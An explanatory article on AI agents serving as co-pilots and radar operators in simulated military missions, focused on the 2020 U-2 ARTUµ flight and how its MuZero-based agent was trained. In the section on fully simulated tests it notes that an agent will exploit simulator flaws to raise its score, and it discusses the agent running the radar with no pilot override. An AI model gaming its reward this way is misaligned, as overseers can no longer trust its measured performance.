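# AI agents as co-pilots and radar operators in simulated military aircraft missions

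## The jobs being handed over and what a simulated mission is

Machines have done routine work on military aircraft for decades. Autopilots hold a heading, and radar computers pick echoes out of noise. An AI agent, a program that receives observations and chooses actions to reach a goal, also takes over some of the crew's decisions. Air forces and their suppliers have tried such agents as co-pilots and radar operators, mostly in simulation and occasionally aboard real aircraft. In the best-known trial, in December 2020, an agent named ARTUµ directed the radar of a U.S. Air Force U-2 spy plane during a simulated missile strike.

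Accounts of that flight disagreed about the agent's job. Defense One's *The Air Force Used AI to Operate the Radar on a U-2* described it as a radar operator. Will Roper, then the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, called it the "mission commander", a phrase that reached the wider press through The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*. The two jobs involve different work, and on many aircraft different people do them.

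### Four jobs on one aircraft

Flying means keeping the aircraft in the air and getting it where it needs to be. Operating the sensors, which engineers call sensor management, means deciding where to point a radar or camera, for how long and for what purpose. The mission commander decides how the crew pursues its aims, including whether to continue, turn back or switch targets. Releasing weapons includes both deciding to fire and firing. In a single-seat fighter, one person does all four jobs, so it is easy to mistake them for one.

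A reconnaissance flight by an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, divides these jobs among several people. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes how one crew launches the drone near the area of operations, then passes control over a satellite link to a second crew in the United States. In the second crew, the pilot flies the drone and a sensor operator beside the pilot runs the camera turret. A mission intelligence coordinator, who controls neither the aircraft nor the camera, relays information about threats and terrain from the unit on the ground. Image analysts elsewhere watch the same video. An air operations center decides where the drone goes and can change its task mid-flight. If the troops need a strike, a controller on the ground radios the crew to request one.

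According to the U.S. Air Force's description of the Reaper, the pilot commands the mission and the sensor operator guides the weapons. So a single strike can involve a controller who requests it, a pilot and a sensor operator.

The person in command does not have to be a pilot, though. On maritime patrol aircraft such as the P-8 Poseidon, a tactical coordinator directs the hunt for submarines from the cabin, and in some countries that person is also the mission commander. In the U.S. Air Force's transport and tanker arm, by contrast, the pilot in command is responsible for the safe completion of the mission, the operation of the aircraft and the welfare of everyone aboard, as *Aircraft Commander* (Bordenave, 2024) explains.

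The U-2 is unusual in having one seat and a large team on the ground. Its pilot flies above 70,000 feet in a full pressure suit, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U-2S/TU-2S* (2026), while data links send camera, radar and signals data to the ground. A pilot quoted in Business Insider's *U-2 spy planes have lurked all over the world for 64 years* said almost 300 analysts receive that data. An agent that takes over the radar therefore relieves the pilot of one of several jobs, while analysts on the ground still interpret most of the intelligence.

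### One radar, two places to look

A radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and detects the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance to the target. An echo from one nautical mile away comes back after 12.35 microseconds, and an echo from 100 nautical miles after a little over 1.2 milliseconds. The antenna focuses the burst into a beam, and the direction of the beam gives the direction of the target. If the target is moving toward or away from the radar, the frequency of the echo shifts (the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren), and the shift gives the target's speed toward or away from the radar. The radar's computer combines repeated measurements into a track, which is a running estimate of one target's position and motion.

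When a radar antenna points down, the echo from the ground can drown out the echo from a low-flying aircraft. Doppler processing filters out the ground echo. The computer uses the motion of the aircraft carrying the radar to work out how fast the ground is moving relative to it, then discards every echo with the matching frequency shift. This works well for detecting fighters and trucks driving on a road, but it also discards the echo from a parked missile launcher, which is stationary like the ground.

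The crew needs a picture of the ground to find the parked launcher, and synthetic aperture radar provides one. The radar keeps illuminating the same patch while the aircraft flies past, and a computer combines the echoes as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of the flight path had received them. Doerry and Dickey, of Sandia National Laboratories, explain that the result is typically a two-dimensional image, with distance from the radar as one of its dimensions. The processing brings into focus only what stays still while the radar collects its echoes, a weakness that mirrors the one above. Winkler (2013), in *An Investigation into Ground Moving Target Indication (GMTI)*, therefore judged the technique inherently ill suited to finding things that move.

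The two searches thus require the radar to work in opposite ways. To find fighters, it sweeps a large volume of sky repeatedly and discards echoes from the ground, while to find a parked launcher, it dwells on one patch of ground and keeps those echoes. If one image takes 20 seconds, a fighter approaching at 300 meters per second covers six kilometers before the radar searches the sky again. A modern antenna that steers its beam electronically can switch between tasks in much less than a second, which reduces the conflict, but the radar still can't search the sky while it is fully occupied with the ground.

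The Air Force gave this choice to ARTUµ. In Roper's words, reprinted in Fortune (2020), the agent decided between "missile hunting versus self-protection". *The Eyes and Ears of the U-2* (Pentzer, 2024) describes the aircraft's ASARS-2 radar as an instrument for locating stationary and moving ground targets, and credits a separate electronic warfare system with warning of threats. It does not mention using the radar to search for aircraft. Yet in *AI Copilot*, the U.S. Air Force's official announcement of the flight, the pilot watches for threatening aircraft while sharing the radar with the agent. The announcement does not explain how the radar helped find those aircraft.

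### How an agent learns from reward

An engineer could write rules by hand for dividing the radar's time, such as one ground image, then one sweep of the sky, and so on. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software* (Källström and Heintz, 2019) gives a clear account of this method in a military setting. Källström and Heintz connected learning agents to software that supplies simulated aircraft for training fighter pilots.

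Training runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as the current tracks and the time since the radar last swept each part of the sky. It then picks an action, such as imaging a certain valley. The environment, which during training is a simulator, computes what happens next and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Finding a launcher might bring +10, while letting a fighter come close unseen might bring a negative reward, or penalty.

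The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes is its policy, written π. Källström and Heintz measure how good a policy is by the total reward that it can expect from a starting situation *s*:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t}\;\middle|\;s_{0}=s\right]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* when the agent follows the policy π throughout. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The sum is the discounted return. 𝔼 is the average of this return over the random variation between runs, and training is a search for the policy that maximizes that average.

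The discount factor can reverse a decision. An agent that watches only the ground might find a launcher at step 2, earning 10 points, and miss a fighter that shoots the aircraft down at step 5, for a penalty of 50. With γ = 0.9 the return is 8.1 − 29.5, or about −21, and training steers the agent away from this behavior. With γ = 0.5 the return is 2.5 − 1.6, or about +0.9, so the same behavior scores better than doing nothing. Whoever sets the rewards and the discount factor therefore decides before the mission how much danger to the aircraft a launcher is worth.

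An agent cannot learn about actions that it never tries, so it has to explore. A common recipe makes it choose at random with some small probability and otherwise take the action that it currently rates highest, with less and less randomness as training goes on. In a toy problem the ratings fit in a table. Real problems have far too many situations for that, and a neural network estimates the ratings, or the policy itself, instead. (MuZero, the algorithm behind the U-2 agent, also learns a model of its environment and plans with it.)

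Källström and Heintz list several reasons why air combat is harder than the games on which researchers developed these methods. Sensor limits and jamming hide part of the situation from the agent. It must cooperate with allies as well as beat enemies. The most important reward often comes only at the end, when one side has won, so it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions led to it. These difficulties increase the number of trials needed, and a detailed simulator is slow and expensive to run.

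Training an agent this way in a real aircraft would be impractical. According to the Air Force, the U-2 agent went through more than half a million simulated training runs. Nobody could fly that many real sorties or accept losing the aircraft in a good share of them. Källström and Heintz note that even for human pilots, cost, limited airspace and the scarcity of enemy-like equipment restrict what live exercises can contain.

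### Three kinds of test

In a simulated mission, the enemy and weapons are not real. The aircraft may be simulated too, or it may be a real one in flight.

When everything is simulated, testers can run a policy through thousands of missions and change one thing at a time, such as the number of fighters or the strength of the radar. No other kind of test gives success rates with small margins of error or lets the agent fail with so little harm. But the results hold only for the simulator. If its designers made launchers too easy to see on radar, or enemy pilots too predictable, the agent will learn to exploit the mistake to raise its score.

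Other simulated missions put the agent aboard a real aircraft, against an enemy that exists only in a computer. The U-2 flight was of this type. The agent took over the sensor after takeoff, and its opponent was another algorithm. A flight like this can show that the software runs on the aircraft's own computers, that its commands reach the sensor in time, and that a pilot can work alongside it. It shows much less about whether the agent would find a hidden launcher. How much less depends on whether the agent receives real echoes from the ground below or artificial ones generated by a computer. The Air Force did not specify which when it announced the U-2 flight.

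The most demanding of these tests uses a real aircraft, a real sensor and a live target, such as a truck disguised as a launcher on a test range or a fighter whose pilot plays the enemy. The agent has to cope with false echoes and with targets that drop out of view for reasons no programmer anticipated. Testers can see whether behavior learned in simulation carries over to a real aircraft, which is called transfer. But the pretend enemy follows safety rules and does not shoot, so its behavior is still a guess about what a real enemy would do. Testers also get few flights, and an agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding on ten flights in a row.

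### A ladder of authority

An agent can pass any of these tests whether it has a lot of authority over the mission or very little. Four levels of authority, ranked by how much the agent decides, from least to most, help separate claims about authority from claims about skill.

1. The agent advises. It might recommend a sweep of the northern sky, and a human decides whether to make one.
2. The agent controls a sensor. It points the radar itself, and the humans work with whatever the radar finds. An agent that flies the aircraft along a route of the pilot's choosing belongs here too, since it runs a piece of equipment toward an end that somebody else has set.
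3. The agent directs the pilot. It tells a human where to go or which target to pursue. Today this is the work of an air battle manager, a person, usually outside the fighter, who watches the sensor picture and directs pilots.
4. The agent decides to fire.

An agent at any level may or may not be subject to an override, a control with which a human cancels or replaces the agent's decision. Roper wrote that ARTUµ worked without an override for the pilot. Without one, a sensor agent has the final say, though only over a narrow set of decisions. Firing decisions are the gravest, and a human with an override can overrule a firing agent only if there is enough time to use it.

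Other scales focus on the human's role. *Losing the Loop*, an essay by Annett and Giordano (2026) for the U.S. National Defense University, proposes five levels. At the lowest, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a human decides. At the third, it carries out constrained tasks while a human supervises and may intervene. At the fourth, it independently selects and executes actions within a defined set of missions, and humans exercise their authority earlier, through design and authorization. A radar agent without an override would be near the fourth level, although it is only at the second level of the scale above.

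Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not just because autonomy increases. This is a fair warning against a supervisor who watches a screen and approves everything. But by that measure alone, the unsupervised radar agent would be more dangerous than a firing agent under an attentive human, which seems right only if the human really is attentive and has time to act. Risk also depends on what the agent controls. An agent that points the radar at the wrong valley can often correct itself on the next look, but there may be no time to call back a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

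## The U-2 flight of December 2020

The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a five-person team at Beale Air Force Base in California, developed ARTUµ. The Air Force founded the lab in October 2019 to create new technology for the U-2, and Major Ray Tierney, a U-2 pilot, led it. According to Defense News (2021), Will Roper visited in the fall of 2020 and challenged the team to update a U-2's software in mid-flight, which took them two days and 22 hours. He then challenged them to build an AI co-pilot.

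Accounts differ on how long the lab had to meet Roper's challenge. The U-2's wing wrote in the U.S. Air Force's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020) that he had set it two months before the flight. All the other accounts put it later. Defense News dates it to mid-November, Curry counts 35 days in *ACC's U-2 Federal Laboratory rapidly integrates Platform One*, and Booz Allen, a consulting firm that worked on the project, claims fewer than 40. About five weeks looks right. The wing also dated the in-flight software update to two months earlier, so it may have confused the two challenges.

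The lab had already done some of the groundwork. On September 22 it used Kubernetes, a program that manages software across several machines, to link four flight-certified computers aboard a U-2. During the flight it loaded new code, including target-recognition software for the aircraft's camera, according to *Clouds, Codes and AI on "The Perfect Platform"*, a post on the specialist U-2 blog Dragon Lady Today. So by November the team knew how to run experimental software on the aircraft without disturbing its flight systems.

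The Air Force's announcement credits only the lab, but much of the lab's technical staff seems to have come from Booz Allen. Besides Tierney, the team consisted of a National Guardsman and three civilians with doctorates, whom the Air Force declined to name to Defense News. The civilians were probably Jesse Angle, Jeannine Abiva and Jeff Hanes. Booz Allen lists Angle as its employee, and a 2021 Air Combat Command photo caption describes the other two as contracted to the lab through the firm. Booz Allen says its people modified the learning algorithm, built two sensor-sharing games for it to practice on, made a web interface for the pilot and arranged the program office's approval.

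DeepMind, the Google-owned company that created the underlying MuZero algorithm, had no part in the project. A spokeswoman told Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, that the company had not licensed technology to the Air Force and had learned of the project from the press.

### In the air

The Air Force dates the flight to December 15, 2020. Kahn gives December 14 and Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* gives December 16, but Roper wrote that it took place on a Tuesday, which fits the Air Force's date. Breaking Defense reported that the mission lasted two and a half hours. The Air Force withheld the pilot's name, identifying him only as a major with the call sign "Vudu".

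ARTUµ received control of the radar only after takeoff. The U.S. Air Force called this a positive handoff, meaning an explicit exchange that leaves no doubt about who has control.

On an ordinary flight, Vudu would have had little radar work to hand over. Dragon Lady Today explains that a ground station normally controls the ASARS radar, sending commands over a data link whenever the collection plan needs to change. If the aircraft has to go back for another look, the ground station sends new waypoints, the positions that mark out a route, and the pilot approves them before they enter the navigation system. Otherwise the pilot deals with the radar only when it displays a fault code, and then types in digits from a checklist. With the radar, ARTUµ therefore seems to have done the ground station's job from on board, although the Air Force described its tasks as ones that the pilot would otherwise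 do.

ARTUµ controlled the radar and looked for enemy missile launchers while Vudu flew the aircraft and watched for hostile fighters. Aviation Week reported that the agent searched the radar's raw data for signs of launchers, and Defense News reported that it passed their locations to Vudu. Nobody has published the steps in between. Dragon Lady Today guessed that the agent first searched a wide area, then took a sharper image of anything suspicious and compared it with known patterns of missile sites. If it found a match, it would have supplied waypoints that kept the aircraft clear of the threat.

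It is unclear whose missiles these were. The Air Force described a reconnaissance mission "during a simulated missile strike". Engadget took this to mean a strike on Beale. Kahn wrote that the reconnaissance helped select targets for a strike. Breaking Defense and Dragon Lady Today took the launchers to be air defenses, which would threaten the U-2. If the launchers fired antiaircraft missiles, finding them also protected the U-2, and the agent was dividing the radar between threats from the ground and the air. If they fired at something else, the agent was weighing the pilot's safety against the success of the mission, which is how Roper described the choice.

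The Air Force set ARTUµ against "another dynamic computer algorithm", and the wing reported that pilot and agent achieved their objectives against it. Presumably this algorithm moved the launchers, the fighters or both. But Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, told Breaking Defense that it was probably a proven program searching for the same targets, which gave testers a baseline for comparison. The wing's phrase "against the dynamic algorithm" fits an opponent better. In either case, the agent's task was easier than it would be in war because, as Aviation Week pointed out, no adversary was using countermeasures to fool it.

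### The breaker box

Roper described the limits on the agent in a Popular Mechanics essay, which The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) quotes at length. He compared them to a breaker box with a switch for each subsystem. On this flight the radar switch was on, giving ARTUµ complete control of the radar, and the switches for other subsystems were off. Operators could set them differently for another mission, such as flying through a field of enemy radars. In Roper's view, people can accept the risk of an AI's actions if they can choose which actions to rule out.

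This design is attractive because its limits don't depend on the agent's good behavior. If a neural network's commands can't reach the flight controls, nobody has to predict what it would do with them. But the design offers no protection within the systems the agent is allowed to control. The pilot had no override that could stop ARTUµ from pointing the radar at an empty valley while a fighter closed in.

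The U-2 carries passive receivers, which detect enemy transmissions without sending out any of their own. Operators often use them to decide where to point the radar. Aviation Week reported that ARTUµ had no access to these receivers, which may have made it worse at its job. According to the magazine, the Air Force withheld access because it cared more at this stage about winning the pilot's trust than about getting the best performance.

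The division of work, as far as the published accounts allow, was as follows.

| Function | Ordinary U-2 flight | December 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | Pilot | Pilot |
| Controlling the radar | Ground station | ARTUµ, with no pilot override |
| Changing the route | Ground station proposes, pilot approves | ARTUµ had "tactical navigation"; the pilot's say is unclear |
| Passive receivers | Often cue the radar | Closed to ARTUµ |

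### Mission commander or pilot in command

Roper announced on Twitter that "this first AI copilot even served as mission commander". Aviation Week explained that the program was given this title because it decided when to use the radar to hunt for missiles instead of for self-protection, whereas pilots normally tell the computer what to do in support of a mission.

Vudu gave a more modest account to the Washington Post, in remarks that The War Zone reprinted. He said the AI's role was "very narrow", although it did its tasks well. "For the most part I was still very much the pilot in command," he said.

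The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft and its safety, and Roper never claimed that ARTUµ was. But no published account describes ARTUµ making a mission commander's larger decisions, such as whether to continue or return to base. It decided only how to divide the radar's time. That decision affected everything else on the flight, but ARTUµ's role was that of a sensor controller, which the title "mission commander" overstates.

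Vudu also had more influence over the radar than "no pilot override" suggests. The antennas of recent versions of ASARS point to the sides of the aircraft, so its heading determines which ground they can cover. A pilot could take a valley out of view by turning, regardless of where the agent directed the radar. Vudu also had Booz Allen's interface, and the Air Force says he coordinated with the agent on the use of the sensor. Neither Booz Allen nor the Air Force has explained whether the interface let him request a sweep of the sky, with ARTUµ making the final decision, or was only a display, which would have left him little to do but watch.

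The designers left out the override deliberately. Josh Benedetti, an Air Force spokesman, told the Washington Post that they did so "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, called this reason disingenuous. Kahn took Benedetti to mean that the Air Force wanted to start a discussion about the limits of automation. The experiment was safe in one respect, because a simulated fighter could not shoot Vudu down after a bad decision about the radar. For the same reason, it could not show how a pilot would feel about the arrangement with a real fighter nearby.

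Roper also claimed that the flight put AI "safely in command of a U.S. military system for the first time". Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI. Pawlyk (2020), in *Air Force U-2 Surveillance Plane Flies First Mission with AI Copilot*, pointed out that F-16 fighters had carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for six years. If the pilot loses consciousness, that system takes over the flight controls, steers the aircraft to safety and then returns control. While active, it has far more authority than ARTUµ had. The U-2 flight was arguably new because a trained policy, rather than rules written by engineers, decided how to use a sensor aboard a crewed military aircraft. Booz Allen more cautiously called the flight "one of the first known uses" of AI on a U.S. military aircraft.

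### Looking for aircraft with a ground radar

Aviation Week and Dragon Lady Today both identify the shared radar as ASARS, which maps the ground, so it is unclear how Vudu could have used it to watch for aircraft. The War Zone noted the day after the flight that the U-2 does not usually carry a traditional air-search radar, although some U-2s have carried one in tests.

The War Zone suggested that the latest versions of ASARS, which steer their beams electronically, might be able to search for aircraft. Dragon Lady Today suggested more specifically that engineers might have modified the radar to look for an approaching interceptor between the pulses of its ground search. The computer could then work out the interceptor's distance and whether it was closing, and warn the pilot with a sound or a display. But the blog doubted that this would be much use, because the U-2's electronic warfare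 system has a longer range than ASARS and most interceptors struggle to reach the U-2's altitude. Antennas that point sideways would also presumably miss a fighter coming from straight ahead or behind.

A simpler explanation is that some or all of the radar was simulated. In Booz Allen's press release, Angle said the project succeeded in "enabling the AI to emulate control of sensor systems" on a U-2. Emulating equipment usually means imitating it in software. If that is what Angle meant, ARTUµ sent its commands to a model of a radar running on the aircraft's computers, while the real radar was idle or in use for something else. Programmers can give a model any air-search mode, so this would resolve the puzzle about ASARS. Booz Allen later described the flight as a "proof-of-concept" on a "notional" mission, which is consistent with either an emulated radar or a real radar and an imaginary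 enemy.

But the Air Force stated plainly that ARTUµ received control of the sensor and "manipulated" it. Roper's phrase "complete radar control" and Aviation Week's report about raw data also suggest that the agent controlled a real radar. Or the agent might have steered the real antenna while a computer inserted artificial launchers and fighters into what it received. Angle had worked on the software and his employer was advertising its achievement, so neither had any obvious reason to play it down. Still, he may have used "emulate" loosely, to mean that the agent did what a human operator does. One verb in a press release is not enough to reject the Air Force's account, but until someone publishes a technical description, it is a reason to be careful about calling the flight a test of AI on a real radar.

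### What "navigation" meant

The Air Force gave ARTUµ responsibility for the sensor and "tactical navigation", but did not define the latter term. Reporters interpreted it differently. Pawlyk wrote that the agent controlled navigation, while Aviation Today (2020) wrote that it "helped navigate the aircraft". Engadget made the strongest claim, that the agent determined where the human pilot should fly.

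Dragon Lady Today's reading seems the most plausible, because a U-2's ground station changes the route by sending the pilot new waypoints, and ARTUµ could have done the same. The blog added that the Air Force had not made clear whether Vudu had to approve the agent's waypoints, as pilots normally do. If he had to follow them without approving them, the agent was directing him rather than only advising him about the route. That would be more authority than control of a radar, and it would partly justify Roper's term "mission commander".

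Roper's essay is evidence for the smaller role. He wrote that the aircraft shut ARTUµ out of every subsystem except the radar, and he gave navigation through enemy radars as an example of a mission for which operators could change the switches. That would be an odd example if the agent were already navigating. It could probably suggest a route but not send one to the autopilot. This is an inference from a metaphor, though, and the Air Force never clarified the point.

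### No published score

The Air Force reported that pilot and agent "successfully teamed" and achieved the mission's objectives. It did not list the objectives or say how many launchers were in the scenario, how many ARTUµ found or missed, how many false alarms there were, or whether any simulated fighter got close enough to shoot. Vudu's remark that the agent performed well is the closest available statement of a result.

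Even a score would mean little without a baseline. Suppose ARTUµ had found eight launchers out of ten. A fixed rule that alternated between ground and sky might have found nine, or the ground station's usual operators might have found five. If Gunzinger is right that the second algorithm was there for comparison, the Air Force had such a baseline but did not publish it. Gunzinger also complained that the announcement gave too little detail to determine what limits the testers had placed on the agent.

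These gaps matter less if the purpose was to test the integration. According to the caption of one U.S. Air Force photograph, the contest between algorithms was meant to prove the technology's capability and its ability to work with a human. A pilot's testimony is some evidence that the arrangement with a human worked for one flight, but outsiders have only the Air Force's word for the technology's capability.

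### What became of ARTUµ

Roper spoke of the flight as the start of a program, telling reporters that week, "It's just a starting pistol," according to Aviation Week. He had already asked the Space Force's software laboratory, Kobayashi Maru, for an AI co-pilot for space operations. Hitchens (2020), in *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, reported from the same briefings that Roper expected ARTUµ or something like it to fly Skyborg drones, which are cheap enough for the Air Force to lose in combat. Roper also thought a future crewed fighter might carry it as an assistant.

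Roper said the Air Force first needed a process for certifying that AI is ready for operations, like the one it has for people. He was meeting the ARTUµ team that day to discuss how to prepare the agent for real missions in support of a pilot. The Air Force was also considering letting hackers attack ARTUµ at DefCon, a hacking convention, the following August. Roper worried about deception. He argued that algorithms like ARTUµ were developed on games with known rules, and that an enemy who does not follow the rules can exploit this.

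Before leaving office on January 20, 2021, Roper told Defense News that ARTUµ had "a really good chance" of entering operations by about that summer. It would first go through potentially millions more virtual missions, some against copies of itself. The lab was already working on another project, which neither Roper nor Tierney would describe. Defense News wondered whether the lab would find another advocate like Roper under the new administration.

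On March 23, 2021, the lab tested Platform One, the Air Force's shared software service, on another U-2 flight. In an article about that flight, Curry mentions the AI co-pilot as a past success but does not discuss certifying it. Curry also describes plans for an accreditation program that would let the command set up more labs like this one.

There seems to be no public record of the Air Force certifying ARTUµ, using it on a real mission or flying it a second time, or of hackers testing it. The lab may have continued the work in secret, or the project may have lapsed after Roper left. Roper, by then running a digital engineering company, later told an audience that the military still could not put AI into operation at "war-relevant speeds", The Cipher Brief reported. The U-2 was still flying years after the summer of 2021. The War Zone's *U-2 Pilot On What It Took To Make Record-Setting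 14-Hour Flight* describes one taking off from Beale on July 31, 2025, for a flight in honor of the type's 70th anniversary.

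## How the U-2 agent was trained

The U-2 lab retrained MuZero, an algorithm that researchers at DeepMind had published about a year before the flight, to run a radar. DeepMind documented MuZero in detail, including the values of its constants, but far less is public about the military version. Nearly all of it comes from Will Roper's articles and interviews, an Air Force announcement and a Booz Allen press release, which together devote only a few paragraphs to training.

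MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned without being given the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, outscoring the best earlier program in 42 of them.

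### Three functions instead of a rulebook

A program that plans has to work out where each possible action would lead. AlphaZero did this with a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero learns to predict the consequences, using three functions built from neural networks:

$$s^{0}=h_{\theta}(o_{1},\dots,o_{t}),\qquad r^{k},s^{k}=g_{\theta}(s^{k-1},a^{k}),\qquad \mathbf{p}^{k},v^{k}=f_{\theta}(s^{k})$$

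Here *o* is an observation, *a* is an action, θ is all the adjustable numbers in the networks, and *k* counts hypothetical steps into the future.

The representation function *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. In Atari, those observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and estimates the policy **p**, which gives a probability for each action, and the value *v*, which is the discounted return from that point on.

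Schrittwieser and colleagues train the hidden state only to predict rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to resemble the world and can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. A radar agent's hidden state could omit the color of the hills, for example. This saves a great deal of computation, but it also means that an engineer can't inspect the network to see where the agent predicts the enemy will be. Researchers have since written several papers on what MuZero's model contains, including *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024).

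### One search, step by step

Before each real action, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree in which each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. The root represents the present situation. For each branch, the program records how often the search has followed it (*N*), the average return it has led to (*Q*) and the probability the policy network initially gave it (*P*). The search makes many passes through the tree. The paper calls each pass a "simulation", although it uses only the networks and not a simulator.

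A pass begins with selection. At each node it follows the action with the highest score:

$$a^{k}=\arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b}N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_{1}+\log\frac{\sum_{b}N(s,b)+c_{2}+1}{c_{2}}\right)\right]$$

The first term favors actions that have done well so far. The second favors actions that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. With the paper's constants, *c*₁ = 1.25 and *c*₂ = 19,652, the last bracket stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long. Rewards vary in size from game to game, so MuZero also rescales *Q* to between 0 and 1.

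Suppose a radar agent can either image a valley or sweep the sky, and the policy network gives these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The numbers here are invented and need no rescaling. After ten passes, the search has tried the valley seven times, with an average return of 0.5, and the sky three times, with an average of 0.6. The valley scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 and the sky scores 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, so the eleventh pass starts by sweeping the sky.

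The pass continues down the tree until it reaches an action that the search has not yet explored, such as imaging the valley after the sweep. In the next step, called expansion, the dynamics function predicts the reward for that action, say 0.1, and a new hidden state. The prediction function estimates the value of the new state, say 0.5, and MuZero adds the state to the tree.

The last stage is backup, in which the program works out the return for the whole pass and updates the averages along the way. For a pass that goes *l* steps deep, the return from the root is

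$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\gamma^{\,i-1}r^{i}+\gamma^{\,l}v^{l}$$

If the sweep itself yields no reward and γ is 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.50. Averaging this with the three earlier results lowers the sky's *Q* from 0.60 to 0.57. After the last pass, MuZero chooses its real action according to how often the search followed each branch from the root.

DeepMind used 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Nobody has published the number for ARTUµ, and the U-2 may have had little computing power to spare. In Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021), Tierney, the lab's leader, recalled colleagues objecting to another project because the aircraft had only one processing board. MuZero might still have worked on a slow computer, since a trained agent in Atari played well with a single pass, and its scores stopped improving at around 100.

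### Learning from experience

The search is only as good as the networks, which know nothing at the start. Training improves them in a loop. The latest version plays games and stores what happened. The training program then picks a moment from a stored game, gives the representation function the observations up to that moment, and runs the dynamics function forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the predictions with the record. The networks' parameters change so as to reduce the total error, or loss:

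$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[E_{r}(r^{k},u_{t+k})+E_{v}(v^{k},z_{t+k})+E_{p}(\mathbf{p}^{k},\pi_{t+k})\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

Here *t* is the chosen moment, and each *E* measures the gap between a prediction and its target *k* steps later, first for the reward, then for the value and the policy. The last term discourages large parameters. For the reward, the target *u* is simply the reward that the agent received. For the value, the target *z* in a board game is the final result. Atari games are much longer, so there *z* adds up the next ten rewards and uses a later search's estimate, written ν, for everything after that:

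$$z_{t}=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{\,n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^{\,n}\nu_{t+n}$$

The policy target π is the share of visits that the search gave each action. A search usually finds better actions than the policy network suggests on its own, so the network learns to imitate the search. The next search then starts from a better policy. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced this scheme with a standard method that uses no search, the agent learned the game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

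Although MuZero is known for mastering games "without the rules", its training requires an outside environment that returns a true observation and a true reward for each action. AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead, except that the program still checks which moves are legal at the root. DeepMind trained MuZero on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A version that needs less data, because it searches its stored games again with newer networks, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

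The U-2 agent could get that much experience only in a simulator, which someone had to program with the behavior of radars, launchers and missiles. Roper wrote in January 2021, in an article that ELE Times republished as *The Air Force Flew an AI Copilot on a U-2*, that the rules of this game are essentially physics. The agent was never told these rules, but learned them by training in software that programmers had written to follow them.

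### Where a radar differs from a board game

The dynamics function in the 2019 paper is deterministic, meaning it predicts a single next state for each hidden state and action. That suits chess, where a move has one result. A radar search, however, may or may not find something, and the best next step depends on whether it does.

If a launcher is equally likely to be in an eastern or a western valley, and a close image of the correct valley earns 1, guessing earns 0.5 on average. A wide scan would reveal the correct valley, so scanning first earns 1. But a model that allows the scan only one outcome can't represent "east" and "west" as separate results. A search that looks beyond the scan therefore finds 0.5 for either valley, as if the scan had revealed nothing. This weakness matters because the agent's job is to decide what information to collect, though the value network partly compensates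 by learning from what happened after actual scans.

The bibliography *‘MuZero’ directory* dates Stochastic MuZero, an extension that handles chance, to 2022, more than a year after the flight. Booz Allen's team modified the algorithm it used and may have found its own way to handle chance, but it has not described the changes.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Reconnaissance is more like poker than chess when the enemy hides its launchers.

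Rare rewards could also make training difficult. MuZero reached superhuman scores in most Atari games but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where a player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning anything. Searching a large area for a few launchers might be similar. The lab could have avoided the problem by making launchers plentiful in training or by rewarding partial progress, but public information doesn't show whether it did either.

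### Two games in under five weeks

Booz Allen says it modified an "open source reinforcement learning algorithm". The MuZero paper came with pseudocode, which has to be turned into working code before it can run. Other programmers have written complete versions, including one by Duvaud and Hainaut that a group of students used in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MuZero*. Neither the Air Force nor Booz Allen has named the version behind ARTUµ. Adapting MuZero is not always easy. The students' agent learned a six-against-six combat game over a semester, but it seemed to play worse than agents trained with comparable methods.

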